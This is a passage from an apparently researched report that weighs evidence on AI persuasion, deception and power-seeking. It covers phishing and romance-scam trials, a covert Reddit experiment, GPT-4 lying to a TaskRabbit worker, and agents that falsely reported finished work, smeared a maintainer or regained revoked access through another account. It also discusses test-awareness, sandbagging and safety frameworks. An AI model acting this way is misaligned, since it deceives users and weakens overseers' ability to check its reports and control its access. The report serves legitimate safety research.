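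Public support for a policy can matter in the same way, especially when voters decide on it directly. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. Suppose 49% of voters oppose a ballot measure, and a chatbot argues against it with 8% of all voters just before the vote. If the effect is as large as in the experiment and lasts until they vote, opposition rises by about 1.1 points to 50.1%, and the measure fails. If the conversations took place ten months earlier and only 14% of the effect remained, as in the 2026 follow-up, opposition would rise by less than 0.2 points and the measure would pass.

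## Fraud trials and reported cases outside the laboratory

People in persuasion experiments know they are in a study, even when the AI's goal is hidden, and this may make them more trusting or more guarded than usual. Fraud trials and incidents from ordinary use partly avoid this problem because the people involved either didn't know that a particular message was a test or had something real to lose. However, the incidents have no control group.

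### Personalised phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick its recipient into opening a link or giving away information. A spear phishing email is written for one particular person. In trials the link is harmless, and researchers count how many people click it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial with 101 participants in four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI working alone, and 56% for emails by an AI with human help. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is roughly 20 percentage points, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts.

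A much larger trial found a clear human advantage. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 university employees. A week before the first emails, staff received a briefing that told them to delete suspicious messages and not to click even if they suspected an exercise. They therefore had a duty to resist, unlike most participants in laboratory studies, but they didn't know which messages were tests. AI-personalised emails got 10.0% of people to click. A senior researcher who spent about seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen people got 24.2% to click.

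Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate of generic phishing, which was about 4%. This comparison flatters the AI. It could personalise emails only for people with some public information online, while most of those who received a generic email had none. People with public information also clicked more often on the generic emails:

| Email | Clicks, people with public information | Clicks, people without |
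|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% | – |
| Personalised by AI | 10.4% | – |
| Generic, written by AI | about 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by a person | about 4.9% | 4.0% |

Like the other rows, the 10.4% figure excludes emails that never arrived. Among similar people, AI personalisation raised clicks by about half over a generic AI email and doubled them over a generic human one. These ratios are still rough, because only about 300 people with public information received each generic email.

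The gap between the AI and the researcher is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison rests on one expert's work. Czybik and colleagues used only openly available models that they could run on their own hardware, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's personalised emails, about half the rate of everyone else. Officials and executives tend to have long public profiles, so the 10% average may overstate how often they would click.

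Each AI email cost about three cents, so a low success rate is enough for an attacker who can use anybody's account, but an attacker who needs one particular person still fails about nine times in ten.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial that sent 108 older volunteers one to three AI-written emails each. Twelve of them (11%) clicked. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently avoided losing money to a real scam only because his bank declined the payment. The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the fraud more effective. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

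A person who clicks because an email seemed genuine or interesting for a moment might not have gone on to enter a password or send money. In all three trials the researchers stood in for a criminal and set the goal, so the results are evidence about what AI can do for a human operator.

### Building trust in a simulated romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts the victim for weeks or months before pushing a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could build the trust this scam depends on.

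Twenty-two people completed the trial, and ten others dropped out. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days in what they believed was a study of how people form relationships online. They thought both partners were human, but one was an agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% of people to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners.

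Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people, so most of the gap would have closed if a few people had decided differently. The puzzle game that the human partners recommended may also have appealed to fewer people than the productivity app that the AI recommended.

The results for trust are stronger. Participants rated the AI higher than the human partners on a combined trust score (p = 0.007), and most sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. But the human partners were university staff with six hours' training who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have more experience and more desperate motives, so the trial doesn't show that AI outperforms them.

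Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight.

They also interviewed 145 people who had worked in real scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translation and drafting replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still handled the step in which victims sent money, because the gangs considered it too important to automate. Cost was another barrier, since trafficked workers were cheaper than AI.

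This is some of the best evidence that AI already helps deceive people who have a lot to lose. But no one can tell how much of the harm would have happened without AI, and the gangs alone set the goal.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which the author of a post awards to comments that changed or significantly challenged their view.

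Some of the accounts claimed false identities, such as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The university defended its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

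The AI accounts earned about 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. Without a published comparison, this figure doesn't show whether the accounts were more persuasive than people arguing on the same posts. It also isn't the share of people persuaded, since one post can attract several comments. Users of this forum ask for counterarguments, so they have less reason to resist than most people, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta.

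The false identities were plainly deceptive, but their effect is unknown because the researchers did not post the same arguments both with and without the invented life stories.

A safer conclusion is that AI-written comments checked by people could pass as human for months in a busy, closely moderated forum, since Dataconomy (2025) reported that no one on the forum flagged the accounts during the experiment. Humans again set the goal, since the researchers decided what the accounts were for and approved what they posted.

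### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle, as Joseph Cox reported for Vice.

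The testers did a good deal in this test, though people often tell the story as if GPT-4 had acted alone. They gave it the task. According to Boing Boing (2023), they also prompted it to reason out loud before it answered the worker, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical reading by thinkingaides of ARC's six-page record of the test, adds that ARC provided the means to pay the worker.

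The case is still good evidence of deception. GPT-4 wrote that it intended to mislead, then advanced its task by lying to a real person who had voiced a suspicion that it was a robot. The published accounts contain no instruction to lie. It is less clear whether the lie changed what the worker did, because a paid worker might have solved the puzzle for a robot too.

The AI Incident Database classifies the case as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The category fits poorly because the testers set the goal and GPT-4 chose only the means. A single conversation also can't show how often the model would have lied.

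### Counting reports from users

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to measure how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They searched X for posts with screenshots or links to conversations in which an AI seemed to be scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. The search worked in four steps:

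1. Keywords found 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap AI model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

They counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the final month, which ended on 12 March 2026. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet, described this 4.9-fold rise as a fivefold increase in "AI deception".

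The incidents counted by Shaffer Shane and colleagues include more than deception. An incident qualified if the AI hid something or acted against its user's wishes, so an agent that openly deleted the wrong files could count. They give no separate total for deception, so readers can't tell from their figures how fast it grew. The evidence for many incidents is also modest. About three-quarters of them (516) got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

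Even a perfect count of reports would not be a rate. The number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = interactions × share with misbehaviour × share of those that someone notices and posts

Suppose people used AI agents three times as much in March as in October and became 1.6 times as likely to post about a problem. Reports would rise 4.8-fold even if the systems behaved as before. The first two numbers are invented, but developers released several new agentic models during those months, so some growth in use is almost certain.

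Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether the increase in reported cases simply reflected more discussion of AI misbehaviour. Posts on that subject rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither comparison adjusts for how much people used agents, and the researchers accept that they cannot tell whether models became more inclined to scheme.

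The observatory that grew out of the study recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. July's count was slightly below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, so the earlier rise did not continue if the method stayed the same. Most of the reports came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026), so the count probably leaves out many problems in other kinds of work.

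Reports also miss lies that users never discover, so a system that became better at deceiving people could produce fewer reports.

### Misreporting work and influencing people

*Scheming in the wild* does not count the incidents in which an AI tried to influence a person. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say only that deceptions most often involved activities the AI had faked. In one of their eight examples of strategic deception, Claude Code misled another AI, Gemini, into transcribing a video. The other seven are mostly about what a system had done, what it was or how it knew something. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data.

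None of the eight cases is a clear attempt to talk a person into a particular act. The closest is a coding agent that invented results to make a bug look fixed and said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". False reports can still change behaviour, since a user who believes a bug is gone stops looking for it. Where people rely on an AI's account of its own work, such reports could weaken their control without persuasion in the usual sense.

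The incident with the highest score, 8 out of 9, did involve pressure on a chosen person. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this. Getting the code accepted was probably part of the agent's assigned task, but it seems to have chosen the method itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe harm to Shambaugh but don't report that he changed his decision.

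*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluator METR, covers a smaller set of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 44 so far, 25 involved both exceeding their remit and deception. METR counts steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions as deception, so this total also doesn't show how often agents tried to persuade anyone.

In most of the reported cases, the AI was trying to finish an assigned task or appear to have finished it. Few suggest that the system had a goal of its own. One possible exception in *Scheming in the wild* is an agent that recommended a design in which it would remain the central coordinator, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. This would be a small example of using advice to keep power, but the admission is weak evidence because language models often agree with an accusation whether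 or not it is true. In a clearer case, an agent regained access it had lost without persuading anyone. After its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, it took over another agent's account and kept posting.

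## Whether the scores predict power-seeking, and their use in thresholds and forecasts

If deception scores predict power-seeking, systems with high scores should also tend to take more money, access or authority than their tasks require. To check this, researchers need both measurements from the same systems, preferably in the same runs. METR's incident collection comes close to providing this, since more than half of its cases involved both deception and an agent exceeding its remit. But METR collected only cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, so researchers can't use the collection to tell whether honest agents overreach less often.

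### Deception and power in the same runs

The best-known benchmark to score both deception and power-seeking is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Akbulut and colleagues list it among earlier tests related to manipulation. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The tested agent reads a scene, picks one of the options and moves on to the scene the game's author wrote to follow it, earning points for achievements in the story. Language models labelled the scenes, recording among other things whether the player's character deceived or manipulated someone and whether the character gained economic, physical or social power.

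Some stories offer far more chances to gain power than others. Pan and colleagues therefore compared each agent with a player that chose at random:

power score = 100 × agent's total / random player's total

If a random player gains 40 units of power in a story and the agent gains 50, the agent scores 125. The deception score works the same way, so a single run gives both. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but they could steer agents towards less harmful choices while keeping them reasonably competent.

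MACHIAVELLI measures which options an agent chooses, so it is weak evidence of skill at influencing anyone. The other characters are scripted, and the game's author decides whether a lie works and what it leads to. The plot can therefore create a correlation between deception and power. For example, if forging a will is the only way to inherit a castle, an agent that tries to inherit it will score high on both.

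Newer benchmarks measure deception more carefully but cover only deception. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) introduces DeceptionBench, which has 180 scenarios in five categories: flattering the user's views, breaking rules or distorting information to reach a goal, evading honest answers, behaving well only when monitored, and deliberately underperforming. None of these is power-seeking. The last two would help a power-seeking system avoid correction, but a model could do either for other reasons.

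*AgentDecept* (2026) gives nine models tasks in simulated everyday apps and checks whether each agent's account of its work matches the record of what it did. The runs average 16 turns, and the researchers keep both the agents' tool interactions and their reports. Someone could therefore use the same runs to count how often an agent acquired access or resources its task did not need. That would measure deception and a simple form of power-seeking together, outside a game.

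Even then, comparing nine models would give only a rough answer. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before researchers can distinguish it from chance, and general capability alone might raise a model's scores on both measures. A more convincing test would be to train one model to deceive more readily and see whether it also starts taking more access.

No published study appears to link deception in games to power-seeking outside them. So a high rating at Diplomacy or Blood on the Clocktower is untested as a predictor of power-seeking, even if it is good evidence of skill at the game.

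### Permission to lie and awareness of being tested

People who bluff well at poker are not known for being dishonest outside the game. Diplomacy permits lying and the mafioso role in Mafia requires it, so a model that lies in either game breaks no rule that the other players expect it to follow. A model that lies only where lying is allowed could get the same scores in every game in this literature as a model that lies whenever it helps, and only a test in which lying is wrong would distinguish them.

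*DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases set in 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with an added inducement to deceive. The inducements are pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict, which come from theories of fraud. Adding them increased deception across the nine models tested, including models that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

A Diplomacy player faces all four, since it can be eliminated, wants to win, writes its orders in secret and has rivals with opposed interests. A deception rate from Diplomacy is therefore closer to *DecepEval*'s induced rate than to its neutral one, and probably overstates how often the same model would deceive in routine work. However, an agent with a real opportunity to gain power would also have an incentive and a chance to hide what it was doing, so the induced rate may be more relevant in that situation, provided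 the test also makes clear that lying is not allowed.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety report for that model, quotes Argon reasoning that if it carried out a certain hack, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon then told itself not to carry out the hack. The decision was good, but this reason would do little to deter Argon in a setting where it expected nobody to write a paper. One quotation can't show how often Argon reasons this way, and thezvi finds mixed evidence on how much Argon's awareness of tests affects its results.

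Awareness of being tested can also raise a score, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may lie as freely as it would in a game. Companies have begun to treat this problem as part of testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

This is less of a problem when hidden-role games are used to test capability. A model will almost certainly recognize that it is playing Werewolf, but it has been asked to deceive, so it has little reason to hold back.

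### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track. The highest risk level for persuasion, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required a model to be persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. This was close to the kind of influence the argument about chosen individuals depends on, because the target had to act despite having a reason not to.

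OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to trace where content came from, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracked risks, which now have to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

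OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. It may have failed on severity, since a manipulated election may cause no deaths. It may also have failed on measurability, where OpenAI could have made a stronger case for removing it. That criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and no persuasion score has been shown to do that. But poor measurement is also a reason to do more research, and OpenAI created a second list, called "research categories", for risks that are not ready for thresholds. It included nuclear risks on that list but not persuasion. thezvi objects that the need for society to act does not excuse the company from acting too.

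Parts of the old category remain under other names. One research category, long-range autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers undermining safeguards, for example through deception or collusion with AI overseers. If OpenAI finds that a model can do these things, that affects which safeguards the model needs once it has also reached a high level in a tracked category such as cybersecurity. In effect, OpenAI treats influencing a chosen person as one step in a larger attack and sets no separate limit on it.

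OpenAI may change the 2025 text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and linked to the 2025 update.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

By contrast, Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

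Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for such models because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have some defences. OpenAI used a similar argument about society's role when it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

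The evidence behind Google's threshold comes largely from experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. These experiments fit the threshold's wording well because they measured what people did as well as what they believed. Counting manipulative tactics would have been easier, but the counts did not consistently predict influence.

Those results are hard to turn into a decision, partly because the framework gives no number for "substantially". In the finance experiments, the manipulating model had a large effect on beliefs but no clear effect on requests to see an adviser, so the decision could depend on which outcome Google considers. An experiment in which people risk about a dollar also can't show whether severe harm would follow. Somebody has to judge that, and frontierrisk criticises the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for relying on internal judgement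 with limited accountability to outsiders.

Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use its models, so its requirement to reduce the risk to an acceptable level applies before external release but not to internal use. Reaching the manipulation threshold would not by itself oblige Google to guard against a model that could persuade the company's own engineers to loosen its restrictions.

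Google's separate level for misalignment might cover power-seeking. It applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google's assessments at this level include risky internal uses. A model could evade oversight by persuading the overseer, but the definition does not mention persuasion, and the experiments with human participants were not designed to test for it.

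### The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's response

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It therefore covers both mass persuasion and influence over chosen individuals, with particular emphasis on long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

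The Code puts power-seeking and deception by a model under a different heading, loss of control. It also lists the ability to manipulate separately from the tendency to do so. A company that follows it closely would need evidence about how well a model can manipulate voters, how well it can manipulate a minister, and whether it would try.

No particular test is compulsory, but evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that the result comes from what the researchers varied, and external validity, meaning that it holds outside the experiment. They must also be reproducible and guard against models that deliberately underperform. A large attitude experiment has very strong internal validity, but applying its results to a minister requires a further argument. A Diplomacy win rate is weak on both kinds of validity, because a model can win through good tactics rather than manipulation.

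OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Code and a Californian law. The framework defines four categories of risk, and manipulation is the only one without graded levels. OpenAI writes that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. They don't include the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, which is part of the Code's definition.

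Monitoring could reveal a propaganda network, because hundreds of accounts would ask for similar material. It is much less likely to reveal that one official approved a contract after a misleading private conversation. Monitoring also happens after a model is released, too late to inform the decision to release it.

The same document's levels for loss of control come closer than anything else in these frameworks to treating deception as an early sign that a model could gain power. They range from deceiving in narrow situations when heavily prompted to being able to hide from monitoring and acquire resources against active countermeasures. A model that plays Clocktower well already meets the deception part of the lowest level. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory and gives no data showing that a model which reaches the first is progressing toward the third.

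### What forecasting questions ask

Under the Code, companies that define levels of risk must also estimate when their models will pass the next one, and may use aggregated forecasts to do so. OpenAI has published no risk levels for manipulation, so forecasters cannot estimate when its models will pass one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's main questions on AI catastrophe don't use a persuasion or deception score. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters tried to persuade each other, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. A later study by the institute, on why people disagree about AI risk, asked whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such an AI might well have to deceive people, but the question would resolve the same way if it didn't.

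### How far a test result should move an estimate

A forecaster who wants to use a deception score has to decide how much it should change the estimated risk. By Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × P(pass if dangerous) / P(pass if harmless)

In this example, a system is dangerous if it has both the skill and the disposition to gain power against people's wishes, and it passes the test if it deceives its opponent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the harmless ones pass. Then 90 dangerous systems and 540 harmless ones pass. Passing multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% to 90/630, or about 14%.

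The table gives the result for this test and three others. All the pass rates are invented.

| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 90% | 60% | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Same game, better models | 90% | 80% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Same game as the first, but half the dangerous systems that could pass fail on purpose | 45% | 60% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
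| Deception at work, where lying is forbidden | 30% | 3% | 52.6% | 7.4% |

In the second row, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. This could happen without any change in the test, because more harmless models pass as models get better at games. Average scores can therefore rise while each pass becomes less informative. Tests that reward other skills have the same weakness. CICERO won most of its games while persuading people less often than they persuaded each other, so a test based on wins would have passed it for its tactics.

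A fail on the first test is more useful than a pass, since it lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to under 3%. The best argument for using games in safety decisions is that a system unable to deceive anyone when asked to is unlikely to do it well unasked. This argument is fragile, as the third row shows. If half of the dangerous systems that could pass choose to fail instead, a fail slightly raises the chance of danger and a pass slightly lowers it.

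Fewer than a third of the dangerous systems pass the last test, but a pass is much stronger evidence of danger because harmless systems rarely pass. Uninstructed deception should therefore count for more than a high rating, even when the deception is clumsy. A fail is only weak evidence that a system is harmless, since most of the dangerous systems fail too.

Three passes that each multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 3.4, but only if the results of the games are independent among dangerous systems and among harmless ones. If general ability explains success at all three games, the second and third passes add almost no evidence to the first.

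Nobody knows the real pass rates, because there is no set of systems known to be dangerous. Researchers could make a partial substitute by training some models to seek access covertly and others not to, then giving both groups the same games. The ratio of their pass rates would be better than a guess, but it would apply only to that artificial kind of power-seeking.

### A draft question

A forecasting question about deception should meet the five criteria for a good test (a specific target, an undisclosed goal, a reason to resist, a real sacrifice and uninstructed deception). It also has to be precise enough for two strangers to agree on the answer. One version is:

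*Consider the first trial published by 31 December 2028 that meets the conditions below. Will it find that an AI model's false statements raised the share of people who gave it control of an account by at least 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero?*

1. The researchers pair each participant with the model at random before the first message, and they count everyone who receives a message.
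2. They instruct the model to obtain lasting control of an account that the participant looks after, and they do not tell the participant about this goal.
3. The participant has agreed to refuse control to anyone unless a written rule allows it, and no rule allows it here.
4. The participant knows that handing over control will cost them $200 they have already earned.
5. The model's instructions do not request or hint at deception, and an honest request for limited access counts as a partial success.
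6. In a random half of the conversations, reviewers replace the model's false statements with accurate ones before the participant reads them. Each half has at least 200 people.

The question is void if no such trial appears by the deadline, because a "no" might then mean only that nobody had paid for the experiment. Only the first trial counts, because if any trial could settle the question, enough attempts would produce a "yes" by luck.

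The sixth condition links the lie to the participant's act, which most existing studies fail to do. However, reviewers' edits might delay the messages or make them clumsier, and participants might refuse for that reason. Reviewers should therefore also delay and lightly reword messages in the half where they leave the false statements in place.

A "yes" could easily mislead people about power-seeking. The model would have deceived someone to gain control without being told to deceive, but the researchers would have given it the goal of gaining control. Removing that goal from the instructions would make the trial a better test of motive, but most models would probably then do nothing interesting, and researchers would learn little about skill from the question. Participants may also suspect that an ethics board will make the researchers refund the $200, in which case the sacrifice is smaller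 than it appears.

A "no" could mislead in other ways. The model might recognise that it was being tested and behave well, or the first team to publish might have used a model that was already a year old. A true effect of 10 percentage points would resolve the question as "no", but an AI that could use lies to win over one extra guardian in ten would be a serious problem for any organisation with many guardians. And if the model persuaded 80% of people to hand over the account with honest arguments, lying could add little, so the question would resolve as "no" even though most people had given the model control.
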